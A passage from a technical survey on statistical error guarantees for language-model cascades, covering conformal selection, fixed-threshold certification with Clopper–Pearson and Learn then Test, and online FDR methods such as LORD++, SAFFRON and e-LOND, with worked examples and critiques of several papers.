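Running the procedure with several scores and using whichever keeps the most inputs can push the FDR far above its target. Suppose every output in a batch is bad and the operator has 20 scores that are independent random noise. With a 5% target, the procedure keeps something at most 5% of the time for any one score. If the operator picks the score that keeps the most, the chance of keeping something can reach 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The FDR equals this chance because everything kept is bad.

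The choice favors a score that happens to rank the bad calibration inputs low and the new inputs high. Under that score, the calibration and new inputs are no longer exchangeable. Bai and Jin call the resulting FDR violation "drastic" in their experiments. Trying several random splits of the labels and using the best one has the same flaw. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) raises this risk for methods that split the data.

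The simplest safe approach is to compare the scores using only the training labels and then run the selection once. When labels are scarce, three newer kinds of methods use them more fully.

**Optimized conformal selection (OptCS)**, by Bai and Jin, chooses the score separately for each new input. It gives the new input a provisional label of "bad" and pools it with the calibration inputs. It then chooses or trains the score by a rule that would give the same result if the new input were swapped with any calibration input. If the output is bad, the provisional label is correct and the comparison is fair. If the output is good, keeping it is not an error, so the p-value does not need to be valid. New inputs may get different scores, which may make ordinary BH fail, so OptCS uses a separate threshold for each input and a final pruning step.

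One version of OptCS chooses among existing scores and requires no retraining. Another trains the score on all the labels but fits the predictor once for each calibration input and once for each new input. With 150 calibration inputs and a batch of 500, it needs 650 fits, which is practical for a logistic regression but not for a large network. Bai and Jin also give a variant that needs only one fit.

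**Adaptive conformal selection**, by Gui and colleagues, retrains the score during screening on the inputs already removed. If the initial predictor is too weak, the operator can also switch to another type of model. In their experiments with language models, adding expert labels for the removed new inputs increased power. If the expensive model supplies these labels, screening must pause until it answers.

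**Full-data methods** avoid setting labels aside. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (Huo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the score from every labeled and unlabeled input and still uses all the labeled null cases for calibration. Its p-value compares the actual result with the results under every possible rearrangement of the new input and the calibration cases. In general, this means recomputing the score for an enormous number of arrangements, but if the score treats the new input and the calibration cases symmetrically, one score for each is enough.

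Lee and colleagues replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most one when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against it. A version of BH for e-values controls the FDR no matter how the values depend on one another, so the method can choose a different model for each new case. With ordinary p-values, choosing models this way can push the FDR above its target. Lee and colleagues designed the method to find unusual cases, such as malicious prompts among harmless ones, and it helped most when reference data were limited. Their reference data contain only normal cases, so a cascade would need an adapted version.

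Qin and colleagues skip p-values and choose the loosest cutoff at which the error rate among the calibration inputs above it is within the target. In simulations, their method matched or exceeded the power of methods based on conformal p-values, especially when the spread of outcomes varied between cases. But they prove FDR control only in the limit of large samples and for a correctly specified model. OptCS, adaptive selection and the full-data methods control the FDR with any amount of data and any model.

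### When keeping inputs saves money

Under the break-even rule of Dou and colleagues, a cascade costs less than always using the expensive model only if the share of inputs the cheap model keeps exceeds $c_1/c_2$, the cheap model's cost divided by the expensive model's. In the misinformation task, the two language models kept about 6.5% and 42% of the new inputs. A cascade would therefore save money only if the expensive model cost more than about 15 times as much per input as the first model, or about 2.4 times as much as the second.

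An operator can sometimes rule out a cascade before building a score. If the cheap model is right on 20% of inputs and the target false discovery rate is 5%, even a perfect score lets the cascade keep only about 21% of inputs, so the expensive model must cost more than about 4.75 times as much for the cascade to lower the total cost. Gui and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question for their score, which would make $c_1$ about 20 times the cost of one answer. If an expensive call cost 50 times as much as one cheap answer, the cascade would have to keep more than 40% of inputs to lower the total cost.

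Calibration adds a one-time cost. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per input, the expensive model costs 10, and the cheap model keeps 40% of inputs. The cascade saves 3 per input compared with using only the expensive model. Running both models on 500 calibration inputs costs 5,500, which the savings cover after about 1,830 new inputs. If the calibration inputs come from the operator's own workload, the expensive model would have answered them anyway, so the extra cost is only 500, which the savings cover after 167 inputs.

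## Fixing one threshold before deployment

Conformal selection sets a new cutoff for every batch, so the cascade can't decide about any input until the batch is complete. The main alternative is to choose one score threshold with the calibration data and keep it fixed. The cascade then compares each new input's score with this threshold and decides immediately, regardless of the other inputs.

This approach also tests hypotheses, but they concern thresholds instead of inputs. For a threshold $t$, the null hypothesis is that the selective error rate

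$$R(t) = P(\text{output unacceptable} \mid \text{score} \ge t)$$

is above the target $\alpha$. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold as safe to use. If $\hat t$ is the threshold that the operator ends up with, the promise is

$$P\big(R(\hat t) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over draws of the calibration data and $\delta$ is often 5%.

### Confidence instead of an average

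FDR control limits the error rate averaged over calibration sets. Suppose nine calibration sets in ten lead to a 4% error rate among kept outputs, and the tenth leads to 14%. The average is 5%, which meets a 5% FDR target. It does not meet a guarantee of at most 5% error with 95% confidence, because 10% of calibration sets lead to a higher rate. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the cascade for a year depends on a single calibration set, and so has reason to want the second guarantee.

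A high-probability guarantee on the error rate doesn't imply a guarantee on its average, or the reverse. The high-probability guarantee doesn't limit the error rate when it fails. If 95% of calibration sets led to a 5% error rate and the rest to 100%, that guarantee would hold, but the average error rate would be 9.75%.

The guarantee also applies to the long-run rate of bad outputs, not to their share in a particular batch. If the true rate is exactly 5% and the cascade keeps 100 outputs, more than five of them will be bad about 38% of the time.

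### Fifty-nine inputs without an error

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold $t$ in advance, and $m$ calibration inputs pass it. Of these, $w$ have unacceptable outputs. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability, $w$ follows a binomial distribution with error probability $R(t)$. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound (1934) is the largest error rate at which the probability of $w$ or fewer errors is at least $\delta$. The operator certifies the threshold if this bound is at most $\alpha$.

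If none of the $m$ kept calibration inputs has an error, the upper bound on $R$ is $1-\delta^{1/m}$, because the chance of $m$ acceptable outputs in a row is $(1-R)^m$. For a 5% target and 95% confidence, $0.95^m$ must be at most 0.05. It is 0.051 for 58 inputs and 0.0485 for 59, so the operator needs 59 kept calibration inputs without an error. A 1% target at the same confidence would need 299.

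The next table shows how many kept calibration inputs a 5% target requires as the number of errors increases. The last column gives the approximate number that conformal selection needs in a large batch, $(1+w)/0.05$.

| Errors among kept calibration inputs | 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% | FDR of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 20 |
| 1 | 93 | 40 |
| 2 | 124 | 60 |
| 5 | 208 | 120 |

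The counts refer to kept inputs, so a threshold that keeps 40% of inputs needs at least 148 labeled ones. Even a good threshold can fail a test this small. A threshold with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of making no errors on 59 kept inputs. If the test uses 93 kept inputs and allows one error, the chance of passing rises to 76%.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the observed error rate. This bound is quick to compute but much looser. When no errors are observed, certifying a 5% error rate with it takes 600 kept inputs instead of 59.

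### Why a search needs a correction

Operators usually consider several thresholds because they want the loosest one that passes. Each additional candidate increases the chance that an unsafe threshold will pass by luck.

Suppose three candidate thresholds keep 59, 93 and 124 calibration inputs, and the true error rate is just over 5% at all three. They pass with at most zero, one and two errors respectively. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 9.3%, even though they share most of their data. An operator who chose the loosest threshold that passed would therefore have about 91% confidence, not 95%.

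Learn then Test, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2021, treats the search for a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. It computes a p-value for each candidate threshold and controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of certifying at least one unsafe threshold. This control is too strict for testing thousands of inputs, but it makes sense here because the operator will use only one of the certified thresholds, and that one could be unsafe.

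With a Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates, a threshold needs 149 kept inputs without an error to meet a 5% target. With 1,000 candidates, it needs 194.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration labels, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each at the full level $\delta$. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed. As in PAC labeling, the procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. In the example, the first unsafe threshold keeps 59 inputs and passes with probability 4.8%.

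The first threshold tested should keep enough calibration inputs to have a chance of passing. A threshold that keeps only 30 can't pass at a 5% target even if the cheap model makes no errors on them, and its failure would end the search. The operator can use training data or unlabeled inputs to find a first threshold that will keep enough inputs.

The proof doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens, which is useful because the selective error rate can rise or fall. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, illustrate this with a loss that equals $1-\alpha$ for a kept bad output, $-\alpha$ for a kept good one and zero for a deferred input, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate. The selective error rate is within the target exactly when the average loss is zero or less. Deferring another bad output lowers the loss,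 while deferring another good one raises it. Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, has its usual finite-sample guarantee only when the loss moves in one direction, so Lin and Dong guarantee their target only in the limit of large samples. With a 15% target on medical exam questions, their method kept 58.7% of answers with a 13.8% error rate. It kept about 7.4 percentage points more answers than a Hoeffding bound did, though that is a weak baseline.

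### Trust or Escalate and longer cascades

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied fixed-sequence testing to cascades of language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. A model gives its verdict if its confidence clears its threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes the method as limiting, at a stated confidence level, how often accepted verdicts differ from people's preferences. The method cut use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%.

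Wu and colleagues calibrate their own cascade with a procedure that is easy to confuse with fixed-sequence testing. It tests thresholds from 0.999 downward and returns the first that passes, even if stricter ones failed. In the three-threshold example, this rule would also certify an unsafe threshold 9.3% of the time. It can also choose a stricter threshold than necessary, since looser ones might have passed too.

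If each model in a cascade of three or more is wrong on at most 5% of the inputs it keeps, the selective error rate of the whole cascade is also at most 5%, because it is a weighted average of the models' rates. The operator has to calibrate each later model on fresh inputs that the earlier ones defer, because these are harder than the rest. The operator must also split $\delta$ among the models. With an equal split among three models and 95% overall confidence, each model needs 80 kept inputs without an error, compared with 59 for a single model.

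### A bound for one threshold, used for many

COIN uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to choose a threshold for question answering, but Wang and colleagues prove the bound only for a threshold fixed in advance. They also describe the search in two different ways. Their formula selects the loosest threshold for which its own bound and the bounds of all stricter thresholds are within the target. If the formula is taken literally, no threshold qualifies, because the strictest ones keep so few calibration inputs that their bounds exceed the target. For example, with one kept input and no error, the bound is 95%. The paper's practical instructions instead select the loosest threshold whose own bound is within the target.

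They argue that this search needs no Bonferroni correction because the true error rate usually rises as the threshold loosens, but an error rate that never falls isn't enough to make the search safe. In the example above, the error rate is the same at every threshold, and the search still fails 9.3% of the time. The search would be safe if it started at a workable threshold and stopped at the first threshold that failed.

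Wang and colleagues tested COIN on two sets of text questions with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 random splits of the data. The average error stayed within the target. This is encouraging, but COIN's guarantee is about how often a calibration set leads to an error above the target, which an average doesn't show.

The COIN paper also reports much higher power than Conformal Alignment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a 15% target and Qwen2.5-14B, COIN kept 85% of the right answers, 36 percentage points more than Conformal Alignment. But the paper counted power as zero in every split where the test error exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment limits the average FDP, so it can exceed the target in many splits without violating its guarantee. The scoring rule may explain much of the gap.

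It would also explain an odd result for another model, Vicuna-13B, at a 25% target, where the Hoeffding version of COIN had a power of 92% and the Clopper–Pearson version had 79%. Hoeffding's bound is never tighter than Clopper–Pearson's, so it can't keep more answers from the same data. Because it is more conservative, it probably left fewer splits with a score of zero.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the same bound to two thresholds. A language model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the model is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the case to a person. The bound covers verdicts from both stages together. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a 20% error target, adding the search stage raised the share of accepted verdicts on Natural Questions, a set of real search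 queries, from 7% to 82%.

Badshah and colleagues' proof also covers only a pair fixed in advance, but their search uses 1,000 calibration questions to compare up to a million pairs. They acknowledge in an appendix that certifying the chosen pair requires a correction, and they report how much a Bonferroni correction worsens the results.

| Question set | Target | Accepted without correction | Accepted with correction |
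|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 20% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 10% | 87% | 0% |

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, because neighboring pairs accept almost the same verdicts. Badshah and colleagues expect a sharper correction to come close to the uncorrected figures, but they don't prove it. They use the uncorrected search in their main experiments, where the average error stayed within the target for all 32 combinations of models and questions. On Natural Questions, the error averaged 18% against a 20% target. If the standard deviation between splits was 2 points, the top of the range they report, about one split in six would exceed 20%. The averages therefore don't establish 95% confidence that the error is within the target, though splits above 20% wouldn't prove the thresholds unsafe, because some of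 the variation comes from the finite test sets.

A bound for one fixed threshold is therefore not enough for a threshold chosen from the same data. A simple fix is to search freely on half of the calibration data, then compute the bound once on the other half for the chosen threshold or pair. This needs no correction for the search. If that choice fails, the operator has to defer every input or collect new labels, because testing the next-best choice on the same half would start another search.

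### Fast and slow reasoning

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) applies fixed-sequence testing to the choice between two modes of a reasoning model. The fast mode answers first. If its answer is too uncertain, the slow mode takes over and writes out a long chain of reasoning. The method limits the average loss over all inputs, compared with using the slow mode for everything. For questions with a known answer, a loss occurs when the cascade is wrong and the slow mode would have been right.

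This target makes the sequence easy to start, because a threshold that sends every input to the slow mode has no loss, and the average loss rises only as the fast mode keeps more inputs. The selective error rate has no such starting point, because a strict threshold keeps too few inputs to judge the rate. But like any limit on overall error, this target allows the loss among the fast answers to be higher than the limit.

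The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, and the results are averages over 100 runs. With a 3% loss limit on MATH-500, the average loss was 2.1%, the slow mode handled 21% of the problems, and the method saved 38% of the tokens. The standard deviation of the saving across runs was 23 percentage points. A threshold that only kept the measured calibration loss within the limit, with no margin for uncertainty, saved 62% of the tokens but had an average loss of 3.5%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, with an 8% limit, the average loss was 6.2% with the margin and 9.6% without it.

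The margin in these experiments was only approximate. The procedure draws a random resample twice the size of the calibration set, then computes a bound that accounts for the randomness of the resampling but not the randomness of the original inputs. When errors are rare, the two sources add about the same amount of uncertainty, so by a rough calculation the real confidence was closer to 88% than the stated 95%. *PAC Reasoning* notes that a guarantee for future inputs must account for both sources.

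The paper also shows that, for a single batch of $N$ new inputs with losses of zero or one, the chance that the average loss exceeds the limit by more than $t$ is at most $\delta + e^{-2Nt^2}$. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $t = 0.04$, the second term adds about 4 percentage points.

### Conformal Cascade

Dou and colleagues fix a different kind of threshold, the misfit limit of a prediction set. In Conformal Cascade, each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and an answer's misfit is one minus its share of the 16. Suppose a model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The misfit is 0.375 for A and 0.75 for B. With a limit of 0.5, the set contains only A and the cascade keeps that answer. With a limit of 0.8, the set contains A and B, so the question goes to the next model. A smaller $\alpha$ raises the limit and leads to more deferral. (The paper's worked example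 pairs the limit of 0.5 with a small $\alpha$, which reverses the relation in its formula.)

Each model has at most an $\alpha$ chance of producing a single-answer set that is wrong, so a cascade of $K$ models has at most a $K\alpha$ chance of stopping at one. Keeping this bound at 5% with three models requires an $\alpha$ of about 1.67%, which makes the sets larger and sends more questions to later models.

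The tighter bound of $\alpha$ assumes that, among the inputs that stop at each model, that model's sets still contain the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Results on one benchmark count against this assumption, although Dou and colleagues call their results consistent with it. If it held, the miss rate over all inputs would be at most $\alpha$, because it is an average of the rates for each model. On MedMCQA, with two Llama models and $\alpha$ at 10%, the miss rate was 13.0%, which Dou and colleagues calculate is 5.4 standard errors too high. The miss rate was 25.4% with $\alpha$ at 20% and 35.1% at 30%. Chance variation from using a single calibration split may explain part of the excess. All the rates were within the $2\alpha$ bound.

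Even the proved bound only loosely limits the error rate among the answers that the small model keeps. On MedMCQA, the small Llama model kept 22% of questions with $\alpha$ at 10%, so up to 45% of its kept answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit for that model. Dou and colleagues don't report the actual share.

The bound also doesn't cover questions that still have several answers in the set at the last model. For these, the cascade returns the most frequent answer, with no guarantee. On MMLU, with $\alpha$ at 10%, the sets at the stopping model missed the true answer 8.7% of the time, but 24.9% of the returned answers were wrong. The small model answered only 31% of questions without deferring, so the average cost was 2.86, slightly more than the 2.7 for the large model alone.

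Dou and colleagues compared the cascade with simple confidence rules on 18 benchmarks and four families of models. The cascade was more accurate in 49 of the 72 combinations and less accurate in 17. They chose each method's best setting by its accuracy on the test questions, so these figures don't show what an operator would get by choosing settings in advance. The cascade's largest loss was for Phi models on AGI-Eval, a set of standardized exams. The small model's sets never narrowed to one answer, so every question went to the large model, where the fallback rule scored 45.7% and a plain majority vote scored 51.0%.

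An operator who wants to keep the single-answer rule can certify it directly by setting the misfit limits, running the cascade on fresh labeled questions, and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate among the single-answer sets. One test is enough because the rule is fixed before the fresh questions are used.

### Calling several models at once

A system with many models can also call several of them for the same input. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) limits the probability that none of the called models is right. It first orders the models by how many past questions each gets right that the earlier ones missed. This can favor a weak model over a strong one. If the first model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a second that gets 78 of those 80 right, and no others, adds nothing. A third that gets only 30 right, including 15 of the 20 the first missed, reduces the number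 missed to five.

For each new question, a router estimates each model's chance of being right, and these estimates determine how far down the list to go. Calibration then finds the smallest cutoff $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\hat R(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ calibration questions on which every called model is wrong. Raising the cutoff can only add models, so this share never rises, and the search needs no correction for multiple thresholds. The guarantee is an average over calibration draws, like FDR control. It requires the operator to fix the order of the models and the stopping rule before seeing the calibration labels.

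CopRoute made the fewest calls on nine of ten datasets at a 5% target and on eight at 10%. On MMLU, with a pool of 11 models and a 10% target, it called about three models per question, compared with 5.6 for RACER-G, an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. CopRoute cost \$1.90 per thousand questions and RACER-G cost \$3.55.

Someone still has to choose among the answers. Kasa and colleagues returned the answer from whichever called model the router rated highest, and 81.0% of the final answers were right. The most accurate single model scored 81.4% and cost \$1.43. A guarantee that the set contains a right answer is most useful when a person or a program can check the candidates.

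### What each method bounds

The table gives the error that each method limits and the kind of promise it makes.

| Method | What it bounds | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal selection | Share of bad outputs among those kept in a batch | Average over calibration sets and batches |
| Learn then Test, applied to the selective error rate | Error rate among kept outputs | Stated confidence for the chosen threshold |
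| Trust or Escalate | Disagreement with people among accepted verdicts | Stated confidence |
| COIN, Wang and colleagues | Error rate among kept answers | Stated confidence, proved only for a threshold fixed in advance |
| Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain, Badshah and colleagues | Error rate among verdicts accepted at either stage | Stated confidence for a fixed pair of thresholds, or for the chosen pair with the correction |
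| Asymptotic calibration, Lin and Dong | Error rate among kept answers | Holds in the limit of large samples |
| *PAC Reasoning* | Average loss over all inputs, relative to the slow mode | Stated confidence, if the bound at each threshold is valid |
| Conformal Cascade, Dou and colleagues | Probability that the cascade stops at a single-answer set and is wrong | At most $K\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets |
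| CopRoute, Kasa and colleagues | Probability that no called model is right | Average over calibration sets |

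## Controlling the false discovery rate as inputs arrive one by one

Many cascades serve users who expect an immediate answer, so they can't wait for a batch to fill. An operator could rerun BH on all the inputs so far whenever a new one arrives, but this can reverse earlier decisions. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 10% target. The first input has a p-value of 0.1, so BH keeps it. The second has a p-value of 0.2. BH then compares the smaller p-value with 0.05 and the larger with 0.1 and keeps neither, but the user already has the first answer.

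A decision can also change more than once. Suppose four inputs arrive with p-values of 0.04, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.01. With the same target, BH keeps the first input until the third arrives, then drops it because the limit falls to 0.033. When the fourth arrives, a second small p-value raises the limit to 0.05, so BH keeps the first input again.

Small batches shorten the wait, but running BH separately on each batch doesn't limit the share of bad outputs among those kept over the whole stream. With batches of one input and a 5% target, BH keeps any input with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If there is plenty of calibration data and the cheap model is wrong on more than 5% of inputs, about 5% of all inputs have a bad output and still pass. If a quarter of all inputs pass, a fifth of the kept outputs are bad. The FDR of each batch is still 5%, because a batch with no kept outputs counts as zero. To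 limit the error over the whole stream, the operator has to test each batch at a stricter level, which reduces power.

### An error budget that grows with each kept input

Online multiple testing sets a level $\alpha_t$ for input $t$ before seeing its p-value and keeps the input if $p_t \le \alpha_t$. The level may depend on earlier decisions but not on later inputs, so every decision is final. The simplest version chooses levels that add up to the target, like a Bonferroni correction spread over time. The levels then shrink toward zero, so the cascade eventually defers nearly everything.

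Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, lets the budget grow. As Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) explain in their review *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, each test uses part of the budget, and each rejection adds some back because a larger set of kept inputs can include more errors at the same FDP.

LORD++, a widely used rule of this kind, divides the target $\alpha$ into a starting budget $w_0$ and a first reward of $\alpha - w_0$. Every later kept input earns the full $\alpha$. A fixed sequence $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ that adds up to one spreads each of these amounts over the inputs that follow. If $\tau_j$ is the position of the $j$-th kept input, the level is

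$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - w_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j \ge 2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

counting only inputs kept before $t$. The first reward is smaller because the FDP's denominator, $\max(R,1)$, doesn't rise when $R$ goes from zero to one.

The table applies the rule to five p-values with $\alpha = 0.10$, $w_0 = 0.05$ and a sequence that halves at each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on).

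| Input | p-value | Level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.025 | Defer |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.0313 | Defer |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0156 | Keep |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0578 | Keep |

The five levels add up to 0.142. Dividing this sum by the three kept inputs gives an estimated FDP of 4.7%, and LORD++ holds this estimate at or below the target at every step. The order of arrival affects which inputs the rule keeps, so it defers the first input but keeps the fifth, which has weaker evidence. BH would keep both if all five inputs came in one batch.

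A run of hard inputs can make the cascade defer every later input. If it defers the sixth, seventh and eighth inputs, the level for the ninth is 0.0099. With 99 calibration inputs and no random tie-breaking, a conformal p-value is at least 0.01, so the cascade must defer the ninth input too. The level then keeps falling, because only a kept input can raise it. A sequence that shrinks more slowly delays this but doesn't rule it out.

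SAFFRON, a refinement of LORD++, deducts nothing from the error budget for a p-value at or below a cutoff, usually 0.5, and twice as much as LORD++ would for one above it. This uses less of the budget when many null hypotheses are false. In simulations of 1,000 tests by Robertson and colleagues, LORD++ had much lower power than BH whatever the proportion of false null hypotheses, while SAFFRON overtook BH once that proportion exceeded half.

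SAFFRON assumes that at least half of bad outputs have p-values above 0.5. The p-values of Conformal Alignment break this assumption because they can't rise much above the cheap model's error rate. If the cheap model is wrong on 20% of inputs, every p-value is below about 0.2 and SAFFRON never deducts anything from its error budget for a test. An operator should instead use the p-values of Conformal Labeling, which ranks new inputs only against bad calibration inputs.

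### E-values and shared calibration data

The standard FDR proofs for LORD++ and SAFFRON also require the p-value of each bad output to be independent of all the others, but conformal p-values are dependent because they share calibration data. *CAP* (2024) warns that, for a given calibration set, bad outputs may get small p-values too often, which can undermine online FDR control. In LORD++, the resulting mistakes also increase the budget for later tests. *CAP* recommends the more conservative p-values of Bates and colleagues, which account for the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

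Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, avoid the independence requirement by using e-values, which average at most one when the output is bad. Their rule, e-LOND, keeps input $t$ if its e-value $E_t$ is at least $1/\alpha_t$, where

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\gamma_t(R_{t-1}+1)$$

and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of inputs kept so far.

The proof bounds what each bad output adds to the FDP. If e-LOND keeps a bad output, then $\alpha_t E_t \ge 1$ and the cascade has kept at least $R_{t-1}+1$ inputs in total, so the output adds at most $\alpha_t E_t/(R_{t-1}+1) = \alpha\gamma_t E_t$. This has expected value at most $\alpha\gamma_t$, and summing over all inputs gives an FDR of at most $\alpha$. Expected values add under any form of dependence, so the FDR guarantee holds even with shared calibration data.

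This protection can greatly reduce power. One valid way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which turns 0.01 into 5. With a 10% target and $\gamma_1 = 1/2$, the first input needs an e-value of at least 20, which means a p-value of 0.000625 or less. Getting a p-value that small requires at least 1,599 calibration inputs.

Xu and Ramdas designed a better e-value for conformal selection, but in an HIV drug screen with a 50% target, their e-values almost always fell below the threshold. As a result, e-LOND had the lowest power of the four methods they compared. A randomized version, which multiplies each threshold by a random number between 0 and 1, had the highest power.

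### Deferrals that can change later

Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, allow a deferred input to become a kept one later, but never the reverse. They call this an accept-to-reject change, since keeping an input means rejecting its null hypothesis. After $t$ inputs, their online BH procedure finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of the p-values satisfy

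$$p_i \le kq\gamma_i,$$

and keeps every input that meets this limit. A new arrival can raise $k$ but not lower it, so the set of kept inputs never shrinks.

Suppose the operator applies this rule to the five p-values in the table, with a 10% target and equal weights of 1/5. The limit is $0.02k$. The first input's p-value of 0.03 is above the limit of 0.02 for $k=1$. When the second input arrives with a p-value of 0.01, both p-values are within the limit of 0.04 for $k=2$, so the procedure keeps both inputs. After five inputs, it has kept the same four as BH.

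Liu and colleagues apply online BH to conformal p-values and call the method OCS-ARC. They prove that the FDR is at most $q$ at every fixed time if the calibration and new inputs are independent draws from one distribution, or under a form of exchangeability. This guarantee doesn't cover a time chosen by looking at the results, such as the moment the cascade keeps its hundredth input. For that case, Fischer and colleagues bound the expected value of the highest FDP the stream reaches. With positively dependent p-values, the bound is $\alpha(1+\ln(1/\alpha))$, or about 20% for a 5% target. Their e-value version keeps that expected value at or below $\alpha$ under any dependence.

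Liu and colleagues tested OCS-ARC on job applications with 400 calibration cases and a 20% target. By the 200th applicant, it had found about 80% of the qualified ones, while an online Bonferroni rule had found about 10%. On TriviaQA, with answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the average FDP stayed below every target at all four checkpoints. The Bonferroni rule is a weak baseline, and the experiments didn't include LORD++, SAFFRON or e-LOND.

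The streams were also short, at 200 to 600 inputs. The weights in the main experiments started at 0.01 and fell by 1% per input. At that rate, the 1,000th input would need a p-value below 0.0001 even if the cascade had kept every earlier input. LORD++ suits long streams better because it restarts its sequence each time the cascade keeps an input.

In a cascade, a late change from defer to keep saves money only if the expensive model hasn't answered yet. The FDR guarantee counts these late changes among the kept inputs. In the five-input example, the limit for the fifth input is 0.08 because the procedure counts four kept inputs, including the first. If the expensive model had already answered the first input and the operator used that answer, only three of the cheap model's answers would reach users, and the guarantee would not apply to those three. The method therefore suits systems where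 deferred inputs wait in a queue, such as one for a human reviewer. TOAD, an earlier procedure that Fischer and colleagues also analyze, gives each input a deadline after which its decision is final.

### Labels that arrive after each decision

An operator who learns whether past outputs were acceptable can recover part of the budget. LORD++ deducts each test's level from the budget as if the output were bad. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) restore that amount when a label shows that the output was good, since the test could not have produced a false discovery. Restoring the amount for input $j$ adds $\gamma_{t-j}\alpha_j$ to the level for input $t$. In the five-input example, if the first output turns out to be good, half of its 0.025 goes to the second input, whose level rises from 0.0125 to 0.025.

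Feedback can also remove the dependence between conformal p-values. After each decision, Lu and colleagues add the input to the calibration set if its output was bad, and rank each new input against all the earlier bad ones. By exchangeability, the rank of the newest bad input is independent of how the earlier ones ranked among themselves. The p-values of bad outputs are therefore independent, but only if every label arrives before the next decision.

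Lu and colleagues prove control only of the marginal false discovery rate, and only for a cautious version of their method. That version gives a reward for a kept input only if its output turns out to be bad, so the p-values of good outputs don't affect later levels. The less cautious versions kept the FDR below the target in experiments but have no such proof for conformal p-values.

The next table gives the power of the bolder versions on 1,000 new cases with a 30% target.

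| Task | Share of good cases | Best feedback method | SAFFRON | LORD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 69% | 30.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Diabetes risk | 50% | 16.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| High income | 25% | 15.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Airfoil noise | 60% | 68.4% | 13.6% | 1.2% |

Part of the feedback methods' gain comes from choosing the best of three scores at each step, while SAFFRON and LORD++ used one at random. The results also show that online testing can lose a lot of power. Selecting every job candidate would give an error rate of 31%, barely above the target, yet the best online method found fewer than a third of the good candidates. In a large batch, conformal selection could find nearly all of them, even with a score that was only slightly informative.

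*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) presents OnlineSCI, a method that uses feedback to adjust the selection threshold directly. After each selected case, it updates the threshold according to whether the selection was an error, in steps that shrink over time. It bounds the realized share of errors among selected cases for any data stream. In an illustration with 20 images and a 10% target, OnlineSCI made eight discoveries, one of them false, while LORD++, SAFFRON and a feedback version of LORD made none. Its realized error of 12.5% was above the target, which the bound allows because it includes a margin that is large when there are few selections.

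### Labels only for deferred inputs

A cascade normally produces the opposite of the feedback that OnlineSCI needs. The expensive model answers only the deferred inputs, so the operator learns whether the cheap model was right on those but not on the kept ones. This also differs from the usual kinds of feedback in online learning. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) explains that full information reveals the loss of every action, while bandit feedback reveals only the loss of the chosen one. In a cascade, deferring an input reveals how both models did, because the cheap model has already answered, and keeping it reveals nothing about either.

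*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model backed by busy experts. Each query sent to the experts to test the model's accuracy lengthens their queue, and the label arrives only after an expert has handled the query.

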